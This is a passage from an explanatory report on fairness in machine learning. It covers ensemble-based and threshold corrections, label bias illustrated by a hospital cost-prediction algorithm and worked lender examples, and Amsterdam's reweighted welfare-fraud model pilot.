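The simplest design treats the ensemble as one model. The developer trains the members as usual, averages their scores, and then uses Hardt and colleagues' method to choose a threshold for each group on validation data. Schweighofer and colleagues tried this because their plain ensembles had sometimes widened the gaps between groups.

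The researchers first tried giving some members more weight than others, either picking the weights that worked best on validation data or basing each network's weight on its fairness violation. Both methods' ensembles fell, on average, between a single network and the plain ensemble in accuracy and fairness, and the results varied widely. Better weightings existed, but the researchers found no reliable way to identify them in advance.

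Thresholds worked better on ensembles because averaging produces more intermediate scores. A single neural network often gives scores close to 0 or 1 even when it is wrong, so moving its threshold changes few decisions. In a typical task, any threshold between 0.2 and 0.8 gave a single network about the same accuracy, and the best value varied from run to run. If seven of ten networks give someone a score of 0.98 and three give 0.02, the average is 0.69, which reflects uncertainty that the individual scores don't show. The ensembles were better calibrated than their members in every task, and each group had a clear best threshold that stayed about the same between runs. Intermediate scores also show which decisions are nearly a toss-up, and reversing those loses the least accuracy.

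In one task, the networks classified people in the FairFace photographs by gender. The researchers compared the rates of positive predictions for younger and older people, and aimed for a gap of five percentage points between them.

| Model | Accuracy | Gap in positive predictions (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Single networks | 89.9% | 14.2 |
| Single networks with group thresholds | 89.4% | 4.8 |
| Ensemble | 91.3% | 14.2 |
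| Ensemble with group thresholds | 91.1% | 5.5 |

The corrected ensemble was 1.2 points more accurate than an uncorrected single network and 0.2 points less accurate than the uncorrected ensemble. When the researchers targeted true positive rates instead, the ensemble's gap fell from 10.7 to 5.4 points with no measurable loss of accuracy.

They also tested a weaker target, reducing the ensemble's gap to the average for single networks. When the networks predicted age, averaging had widened the gap in positive predictions between men and women to 19.4 points. Group thresholds reduced it to 17.6, close to the single networks' 17.3. The ensemble's accuracy rose slightly, from 81.6% to 81.8%, compared with 79.4% for single networks. The thresholds therefore removed most of the unfairness that averaging had added, but the gap already present in single networks remained.

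The small rise in accuracy may come from tuning the thresholds rather than from making the predictions fairer. The uncorrected ensemble used a threshold of 0.5 for everyone, whereas the correction chose its thresholds on validation data, which can raise accuracy even without a fairness goal. The rise was larger on the chest X-rays, where balanced accuracy (the average of the true positive and true negative rates) went from 78.6% to 80.1% after the correction for age.

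The method did not reach its target when the researchers applied thresholds chosen on FairFace to UTKFace, a collection of photographs from other sources. The gap in gender predictions between age groups fell from 18.1 points to 11.7, still far above the target of five. For race predictions, the gap between age groups grew from 13.2 points to 14.9. The method can also widen a gap that was already within the limit. When the networks predicted gender, the average gap in error rates between racial groups rose from 0.4 points before the correction to 3.2 afterwards, because the method allowed a gap of up to five.

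### Constraining each member before the vote

Like multicalibration, group thresholds require records that the developer holds back from training, and in a small dataset that loss matters most for the smallest group. Rystrøm, Fu and Russell (2026), in *OxEnsemble*, designed an ensemble that uses the same records for training and for the fairness correction, in different members. It works as follows:

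1. Give each member its own split of the data into a training part and a held-out part, with the same mix of groups and diagnoses in both.
2. Train the member to predict both the disease and the patient's group from an image. All members share one large network, trained in advance on everyday photographs, and differ only in the small layers they add to it.
3. On the member's held-out part, choose how much its guess about the group should shift its disease score. The chosen setting is the most accurate one that satisfies the constraint, such as a recall of at least 70% in every group.
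4. Let all the members vote on each new patient. The experiments used 21.

The ensemble can train on every record outside the test set, because records that one member holds out for its fairness check can help train another. It doesn't need to be given the patient's group at decision time, because each member estimates the group from the image. Sharing a network among the members also limits the extra computation. Training took about 32 minutes, compared with nine for a single model, and classifying a new image took about as long as with a single model.

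It is not obvious that a vote among fair members is fair. Rystrøm and colleagues rely on a property called competence, which Theisen and colleagues introduced in 2023. For a given patient, let W be the share of members that are wrong. The majority is right when W is below one half. An ensemble is competent if, for every t between 0 and ½,

P(t ≤ W < ½) ≥ P(½ ≤ W ≤ 1 − t)

When t is close to ½, this compares narrow correct majorities with narrow wrong ones. As t falls towards 0, it also includes larger majorities on both sides. Theisen and colleagues proved that the majority vote of a competent ensemble makes no more errors than its average member.

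Rystrøm and colleagues apply this theorem separately to the people in each group who have the disease. An error on these people is a missed diagnosis, so if the ensemble is competent in each group, the vote's recall in each group is at least the members' average recall. If every member of such an ensemble finds at least 70% of the sick patients in each group, the vote does too.

The condition is essential. Two five-member ensembles are each tested on 100 sick patients, and every member finds 60 of them.

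| Members that miss the disease | Patients, first ensemble | Patients, second ensemble |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20 | 40 |
| 1 | 20 | 0 |
| 2 | 25 | 0 |
| 3 | 15 | 50 |
| 4 | 15 | 0 |
| 5 | 5 | 10 |
| Diagnosed by the majority | 65 | 40 |

The first ensemble is competent, and voting raises its recall from 60% to 65%. The second is not competent, because its narrow majorities are always wrong, and voting lowers its recall to 40%.

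Rystrøm and colleagues proved that a recall above 50% for every member guarantees competence if the members make independent errors. When the members' recall is below 50%, voting lowers it further, as in the earlier example of independent votes.

The second ensemble shows why independence matters. All its members have a recall above 50%, yet half of its patients are people whom most members miss. Independent errors would not produce such a group of hard cases, but members that share a network and much of their training data are likely to miss the same patients. Rystrøm and colleagues point out that only the 50% threshold depends on independence. A high enough recall always guarantees competence, because a member with perfect recall misses nobody. They had too little data to find the lowest safe value, but their tests fit the theory. No group was competent when recall was below 50%, and groups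 were competent on the test data when the researchers required a recall of 70%.

A recall measured on a few held-out patients may also be lucky. To be confident of a true recall of k on new data, the developer should require a higher figure on the held-out part:

required recall = k + z · √(k(1 − k)(1/m + 1/n))

where m and n are the numbers of sick patients from the smallest group in the held-out and test data, and z is 1.645 for 95% confidence. For a recall of 50%, the requirement is 65% with 60 patients in each set and 76% with 20. The approximation becomes unreliable below about 20.

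The guarantee is weaker for equal opportunity, because voting can help one group more than another. If each member's recall differs between groups by at most k, the vote's recall gap can be as large as k plus the rate at which two members disagree about sick patients in the group where they disagree most. If the permitted gap is two points and that rate is 15%, the vote's gap could reach 17 points. Rystrøm and colleagues consider this less troubling than an ordinary gap, because a competent ensemble does no worse on any group than its members do on average.

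### Three medical datasets

The tests covered skin disease in Fitzpatrick17k (with groups by skin type), skin cancer in HAM10000 (by age) and glaucoma in FairVLMed (by race). For the two skin datasets, Rystrøm and colleagues used a score called FairAUC. For each minimum recall from 50% to 100%, they found a method's most accurate setting that gave every group at least that recall. FairAUC is the average of those accuracies. For example, if the best accuracies at three minimum levels were 80%, 70% and 45%, the score would be 65%. FairAUC therefore summarizes the whole trade-off between accuracy and minimum recall, not the accuracy of any one model.

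On Fitzpatrick17k, where the smallest group had only 60 positive cases, OxEnsemble scored 67.7%, compared with 58.9% for an ensemble with group thresholds, 57.0% for a plain ensemble, and 51.3% for a single model. Plain averaging thus accounts for about a third of OxEnsemble's improvement over a single model. On HAM10000, OxEnsemble scored 71.1%, the ensemble with group thresholds 69.2%, the plain ensemble 69.8%, and a single model 65.7%, so plain averaging accounts for most of the improvement.

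These scores favour OxEnsemble somewhat. The group thresholds were set with Hardt and colleagues' method, which equalizes rates across groups, while FairAUC is higher when recall in the worst-served group is high. An ensemble with group thresholds set to reach a minimum recall would have scored closer to OxEnsemble.

A cleaner comparison is with OxonFair, the method that OxEnsemble applies to each member, used on a single model.

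| Dataset | Accuracy, OxonFair | Accuracy, OxEnsemble | Fairness violation, OxonFair (points) | Fairness violation, OxEnsemble (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FairVLMed | 65.7% | 66.5% | 1.1 | 0.9 |
| Fitzpatrick17k | 62.3% | 64.2% | 4.8 | 5.7 |
| HAM10000 | 67.9% | 70.7% | 8.2 | 6.7 |

The ensemble was one to three points more accurate, and it violated the fairness constraint less on two of the three datasets. This is direct evidence that an ensemble can recover some accuracy under the same kind of constraint.

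On the glaucoma images, where the aim was equal opportunity, group thresholds on a plain ensemble left a recall gap of more than 11 points, while OxEnsemble kept it below four. Rystrøm and colleagues say group thresholds may fail on medical images because they require group labels, which an image does not contain, and because they need a large held-out set. The experiment did not test these reasons separately, but FairVLMed records each patient's race, so a shortage of held-out data is the more likely explanation. With 50 sick patients in each of two groups and a true recall of 70% in both, the measured gap has a standard error of about nine points, so thresholds that equalize recall on the held-out data can easily leave a large gap on new patients. Schweighofer and colleagues had a much larger set of photographs, which may be why the same correction succeeded there.

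Even on the glaucoma data, the constraint slightly reduced accuracy. OxEnsemble narrowed the gap from six points to below five, but its accuracy was less than a percentage point below the plain ensemble's.

The number of ensemble members seemed to matter little. FairAUC showed no consistent trend as the ensemble grew from three members to 21, although the margins of error were wide. The benefit may therefore come more from reusing the data than from the number of members.

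### Mixing an accurate model with a fairer one

The members of an ensemble can also have different purposes. Zhao and Ng (2026), in *A Model Ensemble-Based Post-Processing Framework for Fairness-Aware Prediction*, keep an existing accurate model unchanged and average it with a simpler, fairer one:

mixed score = α · accurate score + (1 − α) · simple score

The weight α is between 0 and 1. It can be the same for everyone or depend on the applicant's file. The simple model uses few features, which the developer chooses because they lead to small gaps between groups. In census income data, one such feature is years of education. If a fairer model already exists, the developer only has to find the weight. Otherwise the method fits the simple model and the weight together, by minimising

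distance from the accurate model's predictions + λ · gap between groups

A larger λ gives more importance to fairness. The method does not need to know anyone's group at decision time.

A weighted average always lies between the two numbers it combines. If the accurate model gives an applicant 0.8 and the simple one gives 0.4, a weight of 0.75 on the accurate model gives 0.7, and no weight can give 0.9 or 0.3. With one threshold for everybody, the mixture changes a decision only when the two models disagree, so an applicant whom both would approve is still approved. The additive correction in FRAPPÉ has no such limits and can move a score well outside the range of any sensible prediction. The drawback of averaging is that if both models favour the same group and α is the same for everyone, the mixture's gap in average scores cannot be smaller than the simple model's.

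A short calculation shows what mixing can gain. Let E₁ and E₂ be the average squared errors of the accurate and the simple model, and let D be the average squared difference between their scores. With a fixed weight,

error of the mixture = αE₁ + (1 − α)E₂ − α(1 − α)D

The last term is the benefit of averaging, and it grows with the disagreement between the models. Suppose the accurate model's error E₁ is 0.14, the simple model's error E₂ is 0.20, and D is 0.04. The average scores of the two groups differ by 20 points in the accurate model and 4 in the simple one. Equal weights give a gap of 12 points and an error of 0.16. The mixture's gap is halfway between those of the two models, while its error is only a third of the way from the accurate model's to the simple model's, so it is still less accurate than the accurate model alone.

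The loss of accuracy varied widely across the eight datasets tested. In predictions of law students' grades, several mixtures cut the measured disparity from about 0.027 to 0.01 with a small increase in error. In predictions of insurance charges, mixtures built on a random forest did not clearly improve fairness. On census incomes, an earlier version of the paper reports that one mixture reduced the gap in positive predictions to one point with an accuracy just above 76%, which is about what a model would achieve by predicting a low income for everyone. Exponentiated gradient, the in-processing method from Cruz and Hardt's study, reached 83.9% accuracy with a gap of 1.9 points, though its error rates differed widely between the groups.

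Zhao and Ng also checked whether any of their settings was at least as good as a rival method on accuracy, demographic parity and equalized odds, and better on at least one. With random forests, some setting passed this test against all three rivals on a credit dataset and against none on COMPAS. The test favored the mixtures because they could pass with any of several settings, while each rival had only one. Zhao and Ng write that their method "characterises rather than removes" the trade-off, and they do not present it as a way to recover lost accuracy.

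### Thirteen datasets and four kinds of ensemble

*An Empirical Study of Modular Bias Mitigators and Ensembles* describes the broadest test of fairness methods inside ensembles, a set of 2022 experiments with ten methods and 13 datasets of 118 to 48,842 records. Feffer, Hirzel and colleagues published an updated version with eight methods a year later, titled *Searching for Fairer Machine Learning Ensembles*.

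They used four kinds of ensemble. Bagging trains copies of one model on random samples of the records. Boosting trains models in sequence, each trained to correct the errors of those before it. Voting takes the majority prediction of several different kinds of model, and stacking trains another model to combine their outputs.

To compare datasets of very different difficulty, the researchers rescaled each measure to run from 0 to 1 within each dataset, then averaged the results. The table gives some of these relative scores from the updated version. Fairness here is the ratio of the groups' positive prediction rates, and volatility is how much that ratio varied between samples of the data. F1 measures predictive performance by combining precision and recall.

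| Model | Fairness (higher is better) | Volatility (lower is better) | F1 (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single model | 0.42 | 0.18 | 0.70 |
| Single model, in-processing | 0.87 | 0.44 | 0.51 |
| Bagging, in-processing | 0.80 | 0.28 | 0.61 |
| Boosting, in-processing | 0.87 | 0.26 | 0.52 |
| Stacking, in-processing | 0.44 | 0.39 | 0.67 |
| Bagging, no fairness method | 0.31 | 0.08 | 0.93 |

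In-processing doubled a single model's fairness score but lowered its F1 score by 0.19. Bagging recovered about half of that loss, with a small drop in fairness. Stacking appears to have recovered more, but its fairness fell almost to that of an uncorrected model. Boosting kept all the fairness and made the results much more stable, but recovered almost no F1. Feffer and colleagues conclude that a corrected ensemble typically had better or more stable predictive performance than a single corrected model, "but not both".

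The 2022 experiments suggest why stacking can undo a correction. The model that combines the members' outputs can also receive the original features, from which it could relearn the differences between groups. When it received them and only the members had a pre-processing correction, the fairness score was 0.11, compared with 0.83 when it received only the members' outputs. For other ensembles, correcting the members and correcting the whole ensemble led to similar fairness on average. Correcting the members gave more stable results but took more time and memory.

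An ensemble was often unnecessary. Feffer and colleagues also spent up to 20 hours per dataset on an automated search for the combination that best balanced fairness and F1. On seven of the 13 datasets, the search selected a fairness method with a single model.

### Where the recovered accuracy comes from

For any given set of scores, including an ensemble's, the best unconstrained decisions are at least as accurate as the best constrained ones. But ensembling changes the scores, by averaging out chance errors and by allowing scarce records to be used for both training and fairness checks. This shifts the fairness–accuracy frontier, so a model on the new frontier can be both fairer and more accurate than the old model, as the corrected ensemble in the FairFace example was.

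Ensembling can also improve models trained without a fairness constraint. In the 13-dataset study, bagging raised the F1 score of uncorrected models from 0.70 to 0.93, while in-processing with bagging reached only 0.61. The fairness constraint therefore lowered F1 more in bagged ensembles than in single models, even though bagging recovered part of the original loss. On FairFace, by contrast, the constraint lowered the ensemble's score by 0.2 points and that of single networks by 0.5.

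How much accuracy a lender can recover therefore depends on how much ensembling can still improve its present model. If the lender already uses a large ensemble of decision trees trained on a million records, averaging more models will add little. Averaging also will not correct errors that arise because the data lack the facts that distinguish good payers from defaulters in group B, since every model in the ensemble lacks those facts too.

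## What if the unfairness lies in the labels or the data?

Threshold adjustment, recalibration and ensembling all rely on recorded outcomes, or labels, to measure fairness and accuracy. Label bias means that the labels differ from the true outcomes by different amounts in different groups. The claim that unfairness can be reduced only in the data or during training is strongest here, because a correction based on biased labels can improve measured fairness without making the model fairer on the true outcomes.

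### Records that understate one group's repayments

In the original lender example, the records show 200 good payers in group B. Suppose the real number is 250, because branches that mostly served group B counted late repayment as default. The records then list a fifth of the group's repaid loans as defaults. If these mistakes are spread evenly, group B looks like this.

| Risk score | Applicants | Recorded as repaying | Actually repay | Actual repayment rate |
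|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 40 | 32 | 40 | 100% |
| 0.4 | 240 | 96 | 120 | 50% |
| 0.1 | 720 | 72 | 90 | 12.5% |

The scores match the records exactly, so they pass every test of calibration within groups. But a score of 0.4 now means a 40% chance of repayment in group A and a 50% chance in group B.

Recalibration cannot detect this because it compares the scores with the same records, and multicalibration only adds more comparisons with those records. Averaging doesn't help either, since every model in the ensemble learned from them. Test data held back from training contain the same mistakes. The lender would have identical records if only 200 people repaid and every entry were correct, so no calculation on the records alone can distinguish the two situations.

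Some methods use ensembles to look for wrong labels. *Fair-OBNC* (Oliveira e Silva, Jesus and colleagues, 2024) finds people whose recorded label differs from what most of the models predict. It then reverses the most suspicious labels if this brings the groups' shares of positive labels closer together. At a threshold of 0.5, the lender's models predict repayment only for people who score 0.8, so this method would flag just eight of the 50 wrong records. The other 42 are recorded defaults among people for whom the models also predict default. The models also couldn't distinguish those eight from the 80 people in group A who scored 0.8 and really did default.

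Label bias does not distort every measure. After the lender lowers group B's threshold to 0.3, it approves 128 of the 200 recorded good payers and 160 of the 250 actual ones, which is 64% in both cases. The true positive rate computed from the records is correct because the errors are spread evenly among good payers. If all 50 wrong records belonged to people who scored 0.1, the lender would approve only 128 of the 250 actual good payers, or 51%, but the rate computed from the records would still be 64%.

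### Corrections that follow the wrong labels

The false positive rate is less robust. According to the records, the lender's correction left it at 19% in group B and 16% in group A, so equalized odds narrowly failed. But if the mistakes in the records are evenly spread, the lender actually approves 120 of group B's 750 real defaulters, or 16%, so equalized odds already holds.

A lender that trusted its records might still try to close the three-point gap by adding randomness to its decisions in group A until the false positive rate there reached 19%. It would approve 15 more defaulters and no more good payers. The recorded rates would then be equal, but the real ones would be 19% and 16%.

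Researchers can study such effects by deliberately damaging labels they trust. Oliveira e Silva and colleagues did this with a fraud detection dataset, changing labels for chosen groups at increasing rates. They then used their own method to repair the labels. Models trained on the repaired labels scored 150% higher on demographic parity, on average, than models trained on the damaged ones, but some other pre-processing methods gave better predictive performance. The method is also designed to produce similar shares of positive labels in each group, so it could add errors where the true base rates differ.

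*On the Societal Impact of Machine Learning* also uses synthetic data to study different biases in isolation. In separate work on optimal decisions, it identifies cases where a constraint meant to increase fairness leaves some subgroups significantly worse off.

### An algorithm that predicted cost instead of illness

In the best-known case of label bias, the target was recorded correctly but was the wrong thing to predict. American health systems use commercial algorithms to choose patients with complex needs for programmes that provide extra appointments and dedicated nurses. By industry estimates, such tools are applied to about 200 million people a year. *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) examined a widely used algorithm of this kind at a large academic hospital, with data on 6,079 Black and 43,539 White patients.

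The algorithm predicted a patient's medical costs for the next year from a year of insurance claims, without using race. Patients in the top 3% of scores qualified for the programme automatically, and doctors considered those above the 55th percentile. The hospital wanted to know how ill each patient was, and cost served as a proxy, or measurable stand-in.

The score was well calibrated as a prediction of cost. At the median score, Black patients later had costs of $5,147 and White patients $4,995. But at the score that gave automatic entry, Black patients had 4.8 active chronic conditions on average and White patients 3.8. Black patients also had more severe diabetes, high blood pressure, kidney failure and anaemia than White patients with the same score.

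Hospitals and insurers spent less on Black patients than on equally ill white patients. Among patients with the same number of chronic conditions, Black patients cost an average of $1,801 less a year. An accurate prediction of cost therefore had to underestimate illness among Black patients. Obermeyer and colleagues suggest several causes for the spending gap, including poverty, difficulty getting to appointments, distrust of the health system and discrimination by doctors.

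To measure the effect, the researchers simulated replacing healthier White patients just above the cut-off with sicker Black patients just below it, until the patients at the margin were equally ill. This raised the Black share of those who qualified automatically from 17.7% to 46.5%.

They then trained three new models the same way on the same kind of data, changing only the outcome each one predicted. The table describes the 3% of patients each model rated highest.

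| Outcome predicted | Share of all costs | Share of all active chronic conditions | Black patients in the group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total cost | 16.5% | 10.5% | 14.1% |
| Avoidable cost (emergencies and hospital stays) | 14.2% | 13.0% | 21.0% |
| Active chronic conditions | 12.1% | 14.8% | 26.7% |

Each model predicted all the outcomes reasonably well, so ordinary accuracy tests gave little indication that the choice of target would nearly double the share of Black patients.

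The manufacturer repeated the analysis on 3.7 million patients and found that Black patients had 48,772 more active chronic conditions than White patients with the same scores. When it worked with the researchers to predict an index combining health and cost, the excess fell by 84%, to 7,758. The researchers concluded that "label biases are fixable" without new statistical techniques. They tested the new score on existing data, not in a working programme. Diagnoses depend on seeing a doctor, so a count of recorded conditions may still understate illness among people with poor access to care.

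This is strong evidence that the target matters, but weaker evidence that a hospital must replace the model. In another simulation, the researchers kept the original scores and the number of patients enrolled at each score level. Choosing patients at random within each level gave a programme that was 18.3% Black. Choosing those with the highest predicted number of chronic conditions raised this to 26.9%, close to the 29.2% reached by ignoring the cost score. A hospital could therefore have made most of the change without altering the vendor's algorithm, though it would still have needed a second model trained on a better measure of illness.

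### Faulty features

Mistakes in the features are easier to find than mistakes in the outcomes. *Race adjustments in clinical algorithms can help correct for racial disparities* (2024) studied a risk score that used family history, which medical records captured less completely for Black participants. An algorithm that ignored race underpredicted their risk. Adding race as a feature improved calibration and raised the Black share of the higher-risk half from 66.1% to 74.4%. The researchers could detect the underprediction because they could compare scores with outcomes in each group. A hospital can use the same comparison to recalibrate an existing score by group without retraining the model.

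Adding features does not always improve a model when its target is a proxy. *Risk scores, label bias, and everything but the kitchen sink* (2024) examines the choice of features in the health programme that Obermeyer and colleagues studied. If people who live far from a hospital spend less on care for the same illness, adding distance to the model would improve its predictions of cost but also lower the scores of sick people in remote areas.

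### Noise, statistical bias and variance

Where the labels are correct, the split of error gaps proposed by Chen and colleagues indicates what an upstream change should be.

| Part of the gap | Typical cause | Remedy |
|---|---|---|
| Noise | The recorded features predict the outcome less well in one group | Record new features |
| Statistical bias | The type of model is too simple for one group's pattern | Use a more flexible model |
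| Variance | One group has few records, or its members vary more | Collect more records, or average several models |

Of these, variance is the easiest to estimate. A developer can train on samples of increasing size and plot each group's error. Chen and colleagues found that the results fit a curve of the form

error = α · n^(−β) + δ

where n is the number of records. The first term is the variance, which shrinks as records accumulate. The last, δ, is the noise and statistical bias that remain with unlimited data.

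Suppose α is 3 and β is 0.5 in both groups, while δ is 0.15 in group A and 0.18 in group B. With 10,000 records for group A and 400 for group B, the error rates are 18% and 33%, a gap of 15 percentage points. Quadrupling group B's records would halve the gap to 7.5 points. Giving group B 10,000 records would reduce it to three points, which is the difference in δ and does not depend on the number of records.

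In tests on the older census income data, the false negative rate was the share of high earners whom the model missed. The gap in this rate between men and women fell by 40% as the training set grew from 1,000 to 10,000 people. The fitted curves implied that gaps of 4 percentage points in false negative rates and 8 in false positive rates would remain even with unlimited data. For book reviews, by contrast, more reviews of female authors' work might have removed the gap entirely.

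To guide the search for new features, the researchers looked for subgroups with unusually large gaps in error rates. Among managers and executives, the model missed 41% of high-earning women and 16% of high-earning men. In other occupations, it missed 54% and 46%. The researchers suggest that dividing managerial jobs into finer categories might help. When predicting deaths in intensive care, error rates for cancer patients ranged from 12% to 30% across ethnic groups.

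The researchers added no features, so their evidence better supports collecting more records, though they partly extrapolated the effects of larger datasets. Chen and colleagues also excluded biased labels from their study, and none of the three remedies would correct such labels. If the lender collected a million more records from the same branches, it would only estimate the wrong repayment rate more precisely.

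### Correcting scores without correct labels

A lender may know how its records went wrong without knowing which entries are wrong. Sharma and Deshpande (2023), in *How Far Can Fairness Constraints Help Recover From Biased Data?*, describe how such errors change the score. Let η be an applicant's true probability of repaying and s the probability according to the faulty data. If a share ν of good payers appear as defaulters, and defaulters are c times as likely as good payers to remain in the data, then

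s = (1 − ν)η / ((1 − c)η + c)

A lender that knows ν and c can reverse the formula:

η = c·s / (1 − ν − (1 − c)s)

In group B, ν is 0.2 and c is 1, so a score of 0.4 becomes 0.4/0.8 = 0.5, the actual repayment rate. The lender can apply this formula to a finished model's output, but it works only if the mistakes do not depend on other facts about the applicant.

Futami and Ishida (2026), in *Unified Approach for Weakly Supervised Multicalibration*, extend the idea to multicalibration. They use weak supervision, meaning labels that are incomplete or indirect. In one version, the lender has a representative sample of people known to have repaid, the scores of all applicants, and the true base rate, but no reliable list of defaulters. For any band of scores, it calculates

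shortfall = base rate × (share of known good payers in the band) − (share of all applicants in the band) × (average score in the band)

In group B, the true base rate is 25%, and 48% of the actual good payers scored 0.4. Good payers with that score therefore make up 0.25 × 0.48 = 12% of the group. Since 24% of applicants in the group scored 0.4, that figure would be only 0.24 × 0.4 = 9.6% if the score were accurate. The difference is 2.4 percentage points, and dividing it by 24% gives 0.10, the amount by which the score is too low.

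The method depends heavily on the outside information. If the lender used the recorded base rate of 20%, both figures would be 9.6% and the error would be hidden. Futami and Ishida found in experiments that estimates from weak labels can track those from correct ones, and that corrections based on weak labels can improve calibration even in models trained on correct labels.

If the pattern of mistakes is unknown, a small verified sample can reveal it. Suppose the lender rechecks 400 past loans to people in group B who scored 0.4 and finds that 200 were repaid. The standard error is 2.5 percentage points, so the ten-point gap between the score and the repayment rate is very unlikely to be chance. The lender could raise those scores to 0.5 without retraining the model. But it can check only people who received loans, because nobody knows whether a refused applicant would have repaid.

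A small sample can also help in choosing the target. *Detecting, Characterizing, and Mitigating Implicit and Explicit Racial Biases* (2025) returned to the health-cost case using 1,024 patients, 3% of those available, with equal numbers of Black and White patients. It reports that this sample was enough to identify which of three candidate outcomes (total cost, avoidable cost or chronic conditions) led to the least bias.

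Without a verified sample, an audit can only give hints. In *Towards Fairness under Label Bias in Image Segmentation*, Parikh, Frank and colleagues (2026) study labels that are outlines drawn on images, such as the edge of a skin lesion. They look for places where a model confidently disagrees with the person who drew the outline, and compare how often this happens in each group. They call the results proxy estimates because the mistake may be the model's. Their repair also requires a group whose outlines are known or assumed to be more reliable.

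### A fairness constraint that makes predictions more accurate

Blum and Stangl (2019) challenge the upstream claim even for lenders who know nothing about how their data went wrong. In *Recovering from Biased Data*, they proved that under certain conditions, requiring equal opportunity on biased data produces the classifier that would be most accurate on correct data.

Another hypothetical lender has 1,800 applicants in each group, half of them with promising files. In both groups, two thirds of the promising applicants would repay, as would one third of the others. But two thirds of the group B applicants who would repay are missing from the data.

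| Group and file | Applicants | Would repay | Appear in the data | Repay, according to the data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, promising | 900 | 600 | 900 | 600 |
| A, other | 900 | 300 | 900 | 300 |
| B, promising | 900 | 600 | 500 | 200 |
| B, other | 900 | 300 | 700 | 100 |

In the data, only 40% of group B's promising applicants repay. A lender that minimizes recorded errors therefore refuses everyone in group B but approves promising applicants in group A. The true positive rates are then 67% in group A and zero in group B, which violates equal opportunity. The best rule that satisfies equal opportunity approves promising applicants in both groups.

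| Rule | Errors in the data | Errors among all applicants |
|---|---|---|
| Approve promising applicants in group A only | 900 | 1,500 |
| Approve promising applicants in both groups | 1,000 | 1,200 |

An accuracy test on the biased data would show the fairness constraint adding 100 errors, when it actually removes 300.

This works partly because the missing good payers were no more or less promising than the rest, so the true positive rate in the data is still correct. The constraint also stops the lender from refusing everyone in group B without refusing everyone in group A, so the decision depends on both groups' data combined. Among promising applicants, good payers outnumber defaulters by 300 in group A's data, while defaulters outnumber good payers by 100 in group B's. Good payers are therefore ahead by 200 overall, which favours approving promising applicants in both groups.

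Blum and Stangl state this as two conditions. Let r be group B's share of the population and δ the error rate of the best classifier. Let β₊ and β₋ be the shares of group B's actual positives and negatives that remain in the data, and let ν be the share of those positives that the data record as negatives. The conditions are

(1 − r)(1 − 2δ) + r[(1 − δ)β₊(1 − 2ν) − δβ₋] > 0

(1 − r)(1 − 2δ) + r[(1 − δ)β₋ − δβ₊(1 − 2ν)] > 0

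The first condition ensures that the combined data favour approving promising applicants, and the second that they favour refusing the others. In the example, both hold as long as group B is less than three quarters of the population. Sharma and Deshpande proved that in this setting the conditions are necessary as well as sufficient.

Blum and Stangl also showed that the constrained classifier applies a separate threshold to each group's score, even when the scores come from the biased data. This lender could use 0.5 for group A and 0.3 for group B. The proof therefore supports correcting the outputs, even though they present it as a constraint on training.

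The assumptions are demanding. The best classifier must make errors at random and at the same rate in each group, and it must approve the same share of each group. These conditions make the base rates equal. Blum and Stangl acknowledge that equal base rates may be unrealistic, but point to offences that groups commit at similar rates despite very different arrest rates. Their proof also assumes unlimited data. Sharma and Deshpande relax some of the requirements and extend the result to any type of data or model if the most accurate classifier is already fair and sufficiently robust. If the most accurate classifier on correct data is unfair, the fairness constraint cannot recover it.

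Equal opportunity also suits this job better than the other criteria. Equalized odds works equally well when good payers are missing from the data, but is less reliable when they are mislabeled as defaulters, because this distorts the false positive rate. Demographic parity also works under narrower conditions than equal opportunity.

An accuracy loss measured on biased labels can be unreal, even when base rates differ. The original lender's threshold correction added 48 errors according to the records. But if a fifth of group B's good payers were wrongly recorded as defaulters, then of the 240 people newly approved, 120 actually repay and 120 default. The correction then adds no errors, and true accuracy stays at 76.5%. The ensemble that reduced the recorded loss from 2.4 points to 1.2 may therefore have been correcting a loss that never occurred.

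### Amsterdam's reweighted welfare model

Changes to the training data can fail too. From 2019, Amsterdam developed Smart Check, a model to decide which welfare applications needed investigation. The city hoped to investigate fewer people and find more applications with errors. Lighthouse Reports' *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm* analysed the model using results the city supplied.

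The training labels were weak. Developers trained the model on about 3,400 past investigations, and the city admitted that the label "investigation worthy" left room for subjective judgment. More than half of the training cases had that label, whereas caseworkers normally flagged about 7% of the beneficiary population.

For the original model, the results for Dutch and non-Dutch applicants were as follows.

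| Measure | Dutch | Non-Dutch |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged for investigation | 34.6% | 53.0% |
| Wrongly flagged, as a share of the whole group | 13.7% | 17.7% |
| Wrongly flagged, as a share of those with nothing to investigate | 25.9% | 43.9% |
| Wrongly flagged, as a share of those flagged | 39.6% | 33.3% |

The model treated non-Dutch applicants worse on the first three measures and Dutch applicants worse on the last. The city chose to equalize the second measure, to spread the burden of mistaken investigations evenly. On that measure, applicants with a non-Western nationality fared almost twice as badly as those with a Western one.

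Developers then reweighted the training data. Among people labelled as worth investigating, they gave more weight to those with a Western nationality and less to those with a non-Western one, and did the reverse among everyone else. In tests on past applications, this removed most of the gap. But the difference between Dutch and non-Dutch applicants in the last measure grew, as did an existing bias against full-time parents.

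The city tried the reweighted model on new applications between June and August 2023, nearly 1,600 of them according to Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam's High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025). The bias returned in the opposite direction. Applicants with Dutch nationality were more likely to be wrongly flagged than others, and women were 22% more likely than men. The model also flagged more people than caseworkers had, and was hardly better at finding applications that needed investigation. The city ended the pilot in November 2023.

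The causes are uncertain, and some of the reversal could be chance because there were so few applications. If 10% of 800 men and 12.2% of 800 women were wrongly flagged, the difference of 2.2 points would have a standard error of 1.6 points. The two accounts also disagree about whether caseworkers reviewed the same applications during the pilot. Lighthouse Reports says they did not, so the city had no direct comparison. Lighthouse Reports attributes the excess of flagged applications to a threshold that was too low, which the city could have raised without retraining the model, but it gives no such simple explanation for the reversed bias.

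The pilot is good evidence that a change to the training data can pass its tests and still fail in use. It is weak evidence about the value of better labels, because reweighting only changed how much each of the old judgments counted and gave the model no new information about who had made a serious mistake. After the pilot, the city went back to relying on its caseworkers, who had also wrongly flagged women and Dutch nationals more often than others, according to the city's own analysis.

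## Can a language model's outputs be repaired without retraining it?

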